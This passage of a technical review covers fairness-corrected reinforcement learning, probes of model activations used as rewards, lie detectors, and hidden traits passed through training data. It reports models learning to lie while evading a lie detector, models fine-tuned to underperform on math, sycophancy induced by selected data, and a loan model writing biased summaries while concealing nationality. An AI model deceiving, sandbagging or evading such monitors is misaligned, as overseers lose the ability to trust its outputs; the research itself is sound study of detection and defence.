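A smaller part of the shift does affect ordinary GRPO. Scoring responses under the male prompt instead of the female one added 0.379 points to those the model had written for the male prompt, but only 0.088 to those it had written for the female prompt. Half the difference, about 0.15, is a bonus for a response that suits the group in its own prompt. For race, the bonus was about 0.09. A model that maximizes these scores learns to tailor its answers to each group, even where the group shouldn't matter.

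Demir and colleagues' solution is to compare both sets of responses under the same prompt. A simple program, $\tau$, swaps the demographic words in a response, so that "The female patient should schedule a follow-up. She can call tomorrow" becomes the same advice to a male patient. The new objective is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

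Under the female prompt, the left-hand gap compares responses written for women with responses written for men and then reworded for women. The right-hand gap does the same under the male prompt. Any constant the reward model adds for a particular prompt now cancels out.

The program doesn't change phrases like "Black Friday" and "White House", but it also doesn't change names, so it can't turn a letter about Mark into one about Maria. It also swaps words that refer to other people in the response. A language model could rewrite responses better, but it would have to run on every response during training and might introduce its own biases.

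### Effects of training on the gap

Demir and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts that didn't mention people. The resulting model treated groups alike but wasn't very helpful. From their 2,582 counterfactual pairs, they used the 1,737 in which the group shouldn't matter, training on three quarters and testing on the rest. They then compared ordinary GRPO with several remedies, sampling 16 responses per prompt.

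Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful and more biased. After 1,000 training steps, it had the largest gap of all the methods on DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions and the lowest scores from the AI judges of open-ended answers. Reward Expectation Matching with word swapping got the highest scores from those judges and a reward-model score for general helpfulness similar to ordinary GRPO's.

No remedy stopped the bias from growing. At the start, the reward model scored responses written for a group about the same as reworded responses written for the other group. After training with word swapping, it scored the group's own responses 0.41 to 0.97 points higher. Without word swapping, Reward Expectation Matching also ended with a DiscrimEval gap far above the starting model's. In the version with word swapping, doubling $\alpha$ narrowed the DiscrimEval gap but lowered the helpfulness score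 and the judges' ratings.

In other runs, Demir and colleagues mixed in prompts where the group should matter and corrected only the pairs where it shouldn't. The judges still preferred the corrected models to the one trained with ordinary GRPO. But the DiscrimEval gap grew to the same size with or without the correction. The version with word swapping also got fewer questions right when the correct answer depended on the group.

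These results come from one small model and one reward model, and the judges agreed with one another only moderately better than chance. Whether ordinary training appears to increase bias also depends on the test. On BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, every trained model, including the one trained with ordinary GRPO, looked less biased than the starting model.

Demir and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, in which they scored each response under both prompts, swapping its demographic words to match, and used the average as the reward. An average doesn't reward evenness, so a response that scores 10 and 2 beats one that scores 5 and 5. Training with this reward reduced stereotypes, but the model began adding paragraphs of unrequested commentary about demographics, perhaps because such commentary scored well under both prompts.

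Equal scores also don't guarantee equal treatment. If the reward model gives a letter about Maria's dependability the same score as one about Mark's brilliance, the gap is zero and Reward Expectation Matching makes no adjustment. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) instead trains a small Llama model on paired questions, such as ones beginning "I am a boy" and "I am a girl", and rewards it for giving responses with similar amounts of information, measured by entropy. This could detect when one group gets a short answer and the other a detailed one, but two equally detailed answers can still give different advice. A reward based on categories could detect the difference between Mark's letters and Maria's, but only if someone had included brilliance as a category.

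### Fairness constraints on the reward model

Since the reward model causes part of the problem, another option is to change how it learns. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds fairness constraints to the usual training on human preferences. For each group $i$, the method calculates $q_i$, the average probability that the reward model gives to the response people preferred. Under the paper's version of demographic parity, every group's $q_i$ must be within a small tolerance of a reference group's. During training, the penalty for breaking a constraint grows as long as the model keeps breaking it.

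They also tested two alternatives. Equalized odds makes the same comparison separately for pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and those it ranks incorrectly. Their version of counterfactual fairness makes the comparison separately at each level of an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as a student's age when a chatbot is teaching.

With a demographic parity constraint, Gemma-2-2B's bias score on BBQ's ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8, and the scores of two other small models fell from about 12 to 9. These figures compare the reward model's choices with those of the original language model, so some of the improvement may come from reward-model training itself rather than the constraint.

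Choi and colleagues also prove that a policy trained with their reward will be at least as fair as one trained with an unconstrained reward, apart from a small error term. In their experiments, however, they used the reward model to choose between multiple-choice answers or to pick the best of ten responses from a language model, and didn't train a policy with it.

Unlike Reward Expectation Matching, this approach lets later training proceed as usual, without paired prompts. But the constraints require only that the reward model predict people's preferences equally well for each group. If people prefer tailored answers for both groups, a reward model can meet the constraints and still reward the tailoring that Demir and colleagues found. Once trained, the reward model also gives each response a fixed score, so it can't reward a model for giving a mixture of responses.

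### Rewards shared by a set of responses

A developer can also score a whole set of responses and then divide the credit among them. Orney and colleagues call this approach "set reinforcement learning". Their method samples $N$ responses to a prompt, forms smaller sets of $n$ responses from them, and scores each set. A set's advantage is its score minus the average score of all the sets. Each response then gets the average advantage of the sets that contain it.

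Suppose a model writes three A responses and one B, and a pair scores 1 if it contains one of each type and 0 otherwise. Of the six possible pairs, three are mixed, so the average score is 0.5. All three pairs containing the B are mixed, so the B gets an advantage of +0.5. Each A is in one mixed pair and two unmixed ones, so its advantage is (0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5)/3, or about −0.17.

This set reward is the squared-distance reward in another form. If the model writes an A with probability $P$, the chance that a random pair is mixed is

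$$2P(1-P) = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

so maximizing the number of mixed pairs minimizes the squared distance from an even split. But a set reward can also express goals that are hard to state as target shares. Orney and colleagues multiply the average correctness of a set by the variety of its reasoning strategies, as judged by another language model. A wrong answer can then earn a positive advantage if it tries an unusual approach. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRAL*, have a model read a set of attempts and write a final answer, and they reward the set according to whether that answer is correct.

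Running ordinary GRPO on rewards that depend on the group isn't the same as training toward a goal for the whole group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) explains that GRPO rewards each response for beating its group's average, so the responses compete with each other. For example, suppose a response's reward is its quality times its distance from the other responses. Two responses of quality $q_1$ and $q_2$ at distance $d$ from each other get rewards $q_1 d$ and $q_2 d$. After GRPO subtracts their mean, the first response is left with $(q_1 - q_2)d/2$. If the two are equally good, both end up with zero, however different they are, so GRPO doesn't reward the model for varying its answers.

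The paper's alternative, Team-GRPO, rewards each response for what it adds to the group's total. On NoveltyBench, which tests whether a model gives varied answers, a model trained with GRPO converged toward a single answer in every run, while one trained with Team-GRPO continued to vary its answers.

### Small groups and missing categories

Sixteen responses give only a rough estimate of a probability, and the errors don't always cancel out. Suppose the target for type B is 10% and the policy has already reached it. A B response counts toward its own group's share of Bs, so that share averages (1 + 15 × 0.1)/16, or about 15.6%. Under the squared-distance reward, a B response therefore averages 0.10 − 0.156 = −0.056. An A response averages −0.006, which is higher, so training pushes the share of Bs below the target. Comparing each response with only the other 15 removes this bias, as the leave-one-out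 means do in Reward Expectation Matching.

Rewards that use logarithms have a further problem. Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026), in *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, study rewards of the form $\log q$, where $q$ is an answer's share in a target distribution that the algorithm estimates from $K$ responses. Underestimating a share lowers its logarithm by more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it, so the average reward is too low by approximately

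$$\frac{1-q}{2Kq}$$

With 16 responses, the error is about 0.03 for an answer with a 50% share and 0.28 for one with a 10% share. It therefore discourages rare answers most, even when the developer wants to encourage variety.

Larger groups shrink this error but require more computation. Mohri and colleagues show how to eliminate it when the reward is a polynomial in $q$. For example, the algorithm can estimate $q^2$ by the fraction of pairs of different responses that both give the answer, which is right on average for any group size. The logarithm has no exact fix, but they derive a table of corrected values that reduces the error from order $1/K$ to order $1/K^2$ without adding computation during training.

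No correction helps with a category that the model doesn't sample. If all 16 responses in a group are As, they get the same distributional reward, which GRPO cancels by subtracting the group average. When the model writes Bs 2% of the time, 72% of groups contain no B. Some of Kulkarni and colleagues' runs fell below 2% for a category included in the target. When a rare response does appear, forward KL gives a stronger correction than squared distance.

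The starting model must therefore already produce every category. Unless prompted otherwise, Kulkarni and colleagues' model initially wrote nearly all its math solutions in English and its programs in Python. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on correct solutions in all five languages, then chose the version that covered the languages best. The most accurate version would have been a bad choice because it answered everything in its strongest language.

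### Equality by making one group's answers worse

A squared gap shrinks equally whether Maria's letters improve or Mark's get worse, and Reward Expectation Matching reduces it in both ways. In the earlier example, where Mark's letters averaged one point more than Maria's, the correction subtracted 0.2 from the reward for a letter for Mark that was better than his average and added 0.2 to the reward for one that was worse.

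The ordinary reward counteracts the correction's push toward worse letters for Mark. If the scores for each prompt have a standard deviation of 2, GRPO raises a response's advantage by 0.5 for each extra point. With a gap of one point and $\alpha = 0.1$, the correction lowers this to 0.4 for Mark and raises it to 0.6 for Maria. Training still favors better letters for Mark, but less strongly. It would favor worse ones only if the gap exceeded five points.

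Demir and colleagues found that the corrected models kept most of the gain in helpfulness. But they measured helpfulness on prompts that didn't mention a demographic group, so the result doesn't show whether answers to the higher-scoring group got worse. The constraints on reward models have the same weakness, since a reward model can also equalize its accuracy by getting worse for the group whose preferences it had predicted best.

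A developer who wanted to rule this out could keep only the half of the correction that raises the lower-scoring group, though Demir and colleagues tested no objective that does this. The gap would probably close more slowly, and the developer would have to be sure which group was actually receiving worse answers. With the reward model that Demir and colleagues used, women's raw scores would be about 0.24 points lower than men's even if both received identical answers.

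## Using probes of a model's internal state as a reward

An audit of many responses can reveal a prejudice, but it can't show whether a particular statement is a lie, because that depends on what the model internally represents as true. Some researchers therefore apply a small classifier, called a probe, to the model's internal activity and use the probe's output as a reward.

### Training a probe

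As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. A probe takes activations as input and estimates whether some concept applies, such as whether the model is lying. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the list $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total to a probability:

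$$P(\text{lie}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. To train the probe, researchers run the model on texts they have labeled as lies or honest statements and save the activations from one layer. They then adjust $w$ and $b$, but not the language model itself, to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

A probe can learn from few examples because the language model has already largely interpreted the text. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a probe on a small Qwen model that judged answers to science questions. With 100 training questions, it scored 0.805 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight and has a maximum of 1. With 1,000, it scored only slightly higher, at 0.834.

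An accurate probe can still make a poor reward if it gives nearly the same score to everything the current policy writes, because the policy then has almost nothing to learn from. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses probes to reward a model for writing useful training tasks, points out that this can happen even when the probe classifies test examples well.

### Why activations may hold more than the words

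*Inside-Out* (2025) defines hidden knowledge as a case where some function of a model's internal state ranks answers more accurately than any function of its outputs. In three models, a linear probe did better than every output-based score the researchers tried, by 40% on average.

Activations can predict success before the model starts to answer. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to make its prediction at each token match its prediction at the next, and its last prediction match whether the answer was right. Read at the end of the question, the probe predicted success moderately well, and it did about as well using under 1% of the numbers in a layer. Setting those numbers to zero in a single layer cut accuracy on a math test from 75% to an average of 20%, while zeroing random ones made almost no difference. This suggests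 that the model uses the information, though Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, an AI interpretability company's summary of its own experiment, suggests several reasons why a model might make errors even when it holds information about them. The model may not reliably distinguish tasks that call for facts from requests for fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded it for stating made-up claims confidently. Or the part of the network that checks facts may have little influence on what the model writes.

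Other evidence suggests that activations are less informative. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), they mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether the result is true. For example, a model might name Sydney as the capital of Australia because "Sydney" and "Australia" often appear together. Such errors can look almost the same internally as correct recall, so a probe would probably miss them.

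### Features as Rewards

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of Goodfire's experiment. The researchers wanted to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact, in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. A language model with web search can check such claims, but it is too slow and expensive to grade every attempt in a long training run. The researchers had such a model check many claims in advance, then trained probes to predict its verdicts.

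They asked Gemma about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history, and sampled four long answers to each. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out about 5 million checkable claims and looked each one up twice. It found 65% of them supported and 23% unsupported, with the rest undecided.

During training, a localization probe reads the activations at each token of a new answer and predicts whether that token belongs to the same claim as the previous token. This divides the answer into claims. A classification probe then reads the activations across each claim, estimates the probability that the claim is false, and flags it if the estimate is at least 70%.

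The model next gets a separate prompt telling it that a grader has flagged the claim as a possible error. It chooses whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim and writes a short continuation to match. In one test answer, the model had written that the European Commission blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's rail signaling business in 2005. It retracted this, saying it wasn't aware of a blocked purchase in that year. To correct the claim, it would have had to give the right year, 2019. Before training, Gemma maintained 39% of the unsupported claims, and only 15% of its corrections fixed the error.

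Two more probes score the attempt, one for corrections and one for retractions. Prasad and colleagues trained them on about 630,000 attempts that Gemini had graded. These probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the attempt. The reward therefore depends only on the text, and the model in training can't raise it by changing its own activations, although it could still produce text that the probes score incorrectly. Researchers disagree about whether developers should train on internal signals, because doing so may make them unreliable for checking the model.

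Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so a model rewarded equally for both might only retract. Prasad and colleagues capped the reward for retractions at 0.65, compared with 0.95 for corrections, and aimed for retractions to make up 40% of the attempts. They also subtracted an amount $\lambda$ from the retraction score and updated it as training went on:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + 0.2\,(\hat r - 0.4)$$

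Here $\hat r$ is the current share of retractions. If it is 60%, $\lambda$ rises by 0.04 and later retractions earn less. As in MaD-RL, the reward for a response therefore depends on how often the model currently gives that kind of response.

### Where the 58% comes from

When the trained model ran together with the probes, and the probes picked the best of 32 attempts at each flagged claim, hallucinations fell by 58%. The averages over three training runs show where the reduction came from:

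| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained model without corrections in its text | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model with corrections placed in its text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting the claims it resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points come from a change in the model itself, so someone who used the trained model without the probes would get just those 10. The model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less.

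The 35 points come from placing corrections and retractions in the answer as the model writes it. After an early correction, later claims don't build on the error, and the model may also become more careful. Much of this effect doesn't require training. Goodfire reports a 24.9% reduction from placing the original Gemma's own corrections and retractions in the text.

The last 13 points are a net figure. The classification probe caught about 5.4 hallucinations per answer, and the model fixed or retracted 3.1 of them. But the probe also wrongly flagged about 0.9 true claims per answer. The original Gemma stood by 29% to 44% of these true claims, while the trained model almost never did, probably because maintaining a claim always earned a reward of zero, even if the claim was true.

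The reward added something that the labeled data alone did not. When Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma directly on the graded attempts, the whole system reduced hallucinations by 39.4% in a single run, but the model itself didn't improve. The probes were also better than Gemma's own written scores for selecting attempts. When the researchers sampled 256 attempts per flagged claim from the original model, selecting with the probes resolved about 34% of the hallucinations, compared with 22% for Gemma's scores. This fits the idea that a model's activations contain information missing from its written output. However, the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, while Gemma produced its scores without that training, which could explain part of the gap.

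Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini grade the attempts with web search would have cost $344,064 over the first 300 training steps. Computing the probes' rewards cost $3,818, about 90 times less. The comparison leaves out the cost of labeling the probes' training data, which took roughly 1.7 million requests to Gemini with web search. At the same price per request, labeling would cost about $60,000, making the probes about five times cheaper for a single run, though later runs could reuse them.

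Gemini also graded the final results, using the same procedure that had produced the labels. If it consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the probes would learn the mistake and the evaluation would count it as a success. The researchers checked over 500 examples by hand to guard against this. In about 3% of answers, a bad correction or retraction disrupted the rest of the text. For example, the model was midway through an answer about a real Supreme Court case when it said it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it said.

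The reward probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations. In the bluffing study by Bottman and Oblomkov, a probe fitted before training also still worked on models that had learned to bluff. But a probe may keep working simply because training barely changed the model's activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a probe's accuracy hardly changed after reinforcement learning, but discounts the result because the models' activations were almost identical to those of the original models.

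### Preference learning with lie detectors

The probes in *Features as Rewards* predict whether a web search would support a claim, so they reward accuracy rather than honesty and give a sincere mistake the same score as a lie. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) targeted lies instead.

Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples. Each contains background information, a user's question, and two answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the background. In one example, an app has accidentally recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one says everything has been normal.

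Cundy and Gleave imagined a developer with a few expensive annotators who can recognize lies and many cheap ones who prefer a lie if they don't notice it. They trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples, as if the expensive annotators had labeled them, and used it to flag suspicious answers in the rest. They then simulated the annotators' choices with these scores:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
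| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truthful answer | 1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a missed lie a 73% chance of being chosen over the truth and a caught lie a 12% chance. The detector affected training only through these choices. Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on them, then used it to train Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on the existing pairs of answers without having it write new ones.

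A lie that the detector misses still gets the highest possible reward, so this design doesn't guarantee honesty, though training did produce it under several conditions. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the GRPO-trained model lied in only 8% of its answers. The KL penalty also helped, because it kept the model close to a mostly honest starting point. Strengthening the penalty reduced deception toward zero with a detector that caught about 68% of lies, but mattered much less with one that caught about 91%. DPO kept deception below 25% with realistic detectors. Under other conditions, training produced models that lied and evaded the detector.

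Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches over 90% of the relevant lies, a strong KL penalty for moving away from a trusted honest model, and a method like DPO that involves less exploration. They also recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training. Raising the catch rate from 68% to 91% meant accepting false alarms on 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1%, and each false alarm would take up an expensive annotator's time. The KL penalty may be harder to arrange, since many teams that train reasoning models have dropped it. The experiments used only one dataset and models of at most 8 billion parameters.

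### Where the labels come from

A web search could show whether the claims in *Features as Rewards* were true, and anyone who read the background in DolusChat could identify the lie. In both cases, the probe reduced the effort needed to make the judgment. Training a probe is harder when no annotator can judge the property from the response, such as whether a model believes what it is saying. Researchers have tried several ways to get labels for such probes.

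One way to get examples of lying is to use facts that the model knows. Cooney and colleagues asked trivia questions neutrally, kept those the model answered correctly, and then instructed it to lie. This rules out simple ignorance, but the instruction may change what the model believes or start a role-play. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a Secret Service agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and gaze, so it may not have been trying to deceive anyone. In another test, researchers told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen. It was so hard to talk out of this that they thought it might have changed its belief.

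Labels for whether a model is lying are often unreliable. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples by asking models questions neutrally and then under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about each case, about 25% changed. The researchers then fine-tuned whole models as lie detectors, a more powerful method than a probe. The detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on kinds of lies seen in training, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds.

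Another way is to give a model the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to deceive, and train a probe to distinguish the two. Researchers know which instruction the model received, but the probe may learn to recognize the instruction rather than the lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe of this kind caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, a review of a lie-detection contest, reports that each of the five linear probes tested gave reversed readings on at least one unfamiliar dataset, and using a reversed probe as a reward would encourage lying.

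The remaining option is to train a model to have a known fault. Cooney and colleagues wrote instructions for a hidden behavior, such as doing badly on math questions asked in English, and recorded how a model acted when given them. They then fine-tuned the model on those records without the instructions. The models seemed to absorb the behavior, since the math models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new math questions. Three detectors scored only 0.50 to 0.65 on these models, after reaching a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies.

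For the best of the three probes, the researchers asked the model whether it had just lied and read the activations at its yes-or-no answer. This probe still had an accuracy of 0.85 when the researchers gave an ordinary model the instructions for one of the hidden behaviors, so the fine-tuning, rather than the type of lie, seems to have weakened it.

Trained faults have a circularity problem too. To confirm that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already have a way to detect the belief. Cooney and colleagues relied on the model's written reasoning, which excludes any lie the model doesn't spell out there. They conclude that current detectors might help as one tool among several in an audit, but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

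These results make it hard to apply Cundy and Gleave's advice where it matters most. Their detectors could catch over 90% of lies because they were trained on many correctly labeled lies of the same kind. If the labels are doubtful or the lies are new, a developer can't count on that accuracy and may not be able to measure it.

### Evidence for each goal

Most of the evidence so far that probes work as a reward concerns factual accuracy and honesty. *Features as Rewards* taught a model to withdraw or correct claims that were probably false, and Cundy and Gleave reduced lies about information in the prompt. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also uses internal signals as a reward to reduce hallucination. None of this shows that a probe can make a model honest about beliefs nobody can check. Longer conversations are another difficulty, since *PAIR* (2026)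 finds that simple probes fail when earlier turns contain errors.

Evidence is lacking that probes would work as a reward for reducing prejudice. A probe might show that a model has inferred a user's gender, but the model could still treat that user fairly. A lie detector might not help either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses a model that was rewarded in training for favoring loan applicants of certain nationalities but penalized for mentioning nationality. It learned to write more critical summaries of the disfavored applicants. It may have done this by reflex, without intending to deceive, in which case a detector would have had nothing to find. Comparing many summaries would still reveal the bias.

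Evidence is also missing for manipulation. The closest result is an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, cited by Cundy and Gleave, that reduced sycophancy by using a probe to penalize sycophantic responses when choosing among several candidates. If researchers could label enough examples, a probe might detect an attempt to exploit someone. But a probe measures only the model's internal state, so it couldn't show whether the person who kept the gym membership would otherwise have canceled.

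## Finding and removing hidden patterns in training data

To train a probe, researchers need labeled examples of a fault, so they must already know what the fault is. Sometimes they don't, because each item in the training data looks acceptable on its own, but a model trained on all of them still acquires an unwanted trait.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an extreme case, which they called subliminal learning. A language model with a strong preference for one animal wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer the same animal.

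Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A "teacher" model gets a system prompt (a standing instruction) stating that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. It then continues sequences of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards any response containing anything but numbers and separators. The "student", usually a fresh copy of the same model, trains on the remaining responses without seeing the teacher's system prompt. The researchers then ask the student to name its favorite animal.

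Training on numbers might change a model's answers regardless of the teacher's preferences, so researchers also train a control student in the same way on numbers from a teacher with no special instruction. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, using 10,000 lists per student and testing favorite politicians as well as animals. When the teacher's favorite was Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker in a Gemma model and almost absent in a Ministral one. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favorite animal.

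Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the lists of a panda-loving teacher from control lists. Its AUROC was 0.53, so on single lists it did barely better than guessing. Many lists together could still reveal a difference. If the 0.53 reflects a real difference and the classifier's scores follow a bell curve, the average scores for the two kinds of list differ by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and about 1,400 lists of each kind would be enough to detect that. But the auditor would need clean lists for comparison, and would learn only that the datasets differ, not that the difference has to do with pandas.

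Part of the signal lies in how often each number appears. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, drawn according to how often the teacher had put each number first in a list. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transferred preference in small Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must matter more in the OLMo models. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student mainly learns an internal shift that imitates the effect of the teacher's system prompt.

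### When the trait transfers

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. They had a theoretical reason to expect this. If two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs moves its weights in a similar direction, even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait.

Tang and colleagues found that a preference can pass from teacher to student without a shared starting model, but that sharing one makes a large difference. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than any control, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students had a stronger preference than any control, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

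Nief and colleagues had concluded that subliminal learning was a side effect of LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by restricting how a model's weights can change. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected this conclusion by tuning the learning rate separately for each setting. When trained on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, the most restricted student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for an unrestricted student. But unrestricted students also acquired the preference when they had far more data. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer without LoRA.

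In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, on preference data, a stronger KL penalty increased the transfer of a hidden trait, while a weak one led to no transfer. This is awkward for developers because restrictions on training are a common safeguard. For example, the KL penalty helped keep Cundy and Gleave's models honest.

The trait can also be easy to miss in testing if the system prompt differs from the one used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student then named wolves in 98% of its answers under the same prompt, 13% with no system prompt, and 1% under Qwen's usual prompt.

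### Hidden traits in ordinary preference data

Few developers train chatbots on random numbers, but similar effects occur with ordinary text. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student got better at counting letters by training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. Another method, logit-linear selection, needs no new text at all. It scores existing preference pairs by how well a chosen system prompt $s$ explains the preference:

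$$w = \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x, s)}{\pi(y_r \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_r \mid x)}$$

If the system prompt raises the log probability of the chosen response $y_c$ by 0.3 and lowers that of the rejected response $y_r$ by 0.2, the pair scores 0.5. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a system prompt describing an extreme sycophant to select 25,000 pairs from a real dataset of 740,000. They trained five models on the selected pairs with DPO. All five became more sycophantic than models trained on randomly selected pairs, although four were unrelated to the model that scored the pairs. A prompt describing an evil AI worked the same way.

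Hu and colleagues also developed SALVE, a method for detecting such traits. It searches for the system prompt that would make the whole dataset most likely, and expresses it in words. For number lists from teacher models with a preference for a particular animal, the recovered prompt named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. When GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts after seeing examples from the data, none of them named the animal. On the selected preference pairs, SALVE usually found a prompt that revealed the trait in at least one of three runs, but some of its prompts contained no hint of it.

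### Sparse autoencoders

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look for unwanted patterns in preference data before a model trains on it. They need a long list of concepts to check, which they get from a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) gives a standard formula for the first half of the network:

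$$f = \text{ReLU}(W x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $f$ is a longer list of feature strengths, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second half reconstructs $x$ from $f$. Training favors accurate reconstructions that use few features at a time. Many of the resulting features respond to something recognizable, such as a refusal or bold text. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. Researchers work out what a feature means afterward by looking at the texts that activate it.

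Bhalla and colleagues' autoencoder had about 65,000 features. Single features can be very narrow, so the team grouped features that tended to activate together into 814 clusters.

### Comparing preferred and rejected responses

They applied these clusters to about 260,000 preference pairs from Dolci, a widely used open dataset. For each pair and each cluster, they calculated a score $u$, which is the share of the cluster's features that appear only in the preferred response minus the share that appear only in the rejected one.

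They also sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts that appeared in either response, regardless of which response had won. If they had sorted the pairs by $u$ itself, any differences in $u$ between groups would have come from the sorting. They then compared the average $u$ inside each group with the average outside it, using Welch's two-sample test:

$$t = \frac{\bar u_{\text{in}} - \bar u_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{in}}^2/n_{\text{in}} + s_{\text{out}}^2/n_{\text{out}}}}$$

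The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. Suppose a group contains 400 pairs about dangerous requests, and the refusal cluster averages −0.10 in this group and 0.02 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error is then about 0.02 and $t$ is −6, so preferences in this group are unusually unfavorable to refusals.

To remove unstable results, the researchers split the data in half and kept only differences with the same sign in both halves. They ranked the remaining differences by size and displayed them in an interactive viewer, with descriptions written by a language model. A person looks through the examples and decides which concepts the model should learn, and which to suppress or amplify.

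A second version of the test starts with a type of prompt and compares the preferred responses to it with the rejected ones. This can distinguish a dataset that favors refusing unsafe requests from one that also favors refusing harmless requests for advice.

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci with DPO and measured how its use of each concept changed. The first version predicted the changes well ($R^2 = 0.9$, where 1 is perfect) and the second less well (0.58). Using the first version, they found many pairs in which the preferred response complied with an unsafe request, and the trained model did become less safe. Using the second, they found pairs that favored flattering users who had speculative physics ideas, and others that favored adding links on sensitive topics. Almost all the links the trained model produced on those topics were invented.

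### False alarms and missed patterns

With 814 feature clusters and 512 groups, there are 416,768 possible comparisons. If the data contained no real patterns, a 5% significance level would still produce about 20,800 false alarms. The split-half check would remove few of them. A chance difference of two standard errors in the full data has the same sign in both halves about 95% of the time, because a difference that large usually comes from both halves. Choosing a shortlist using one half and testing only that shortlist on the other would be more effective.

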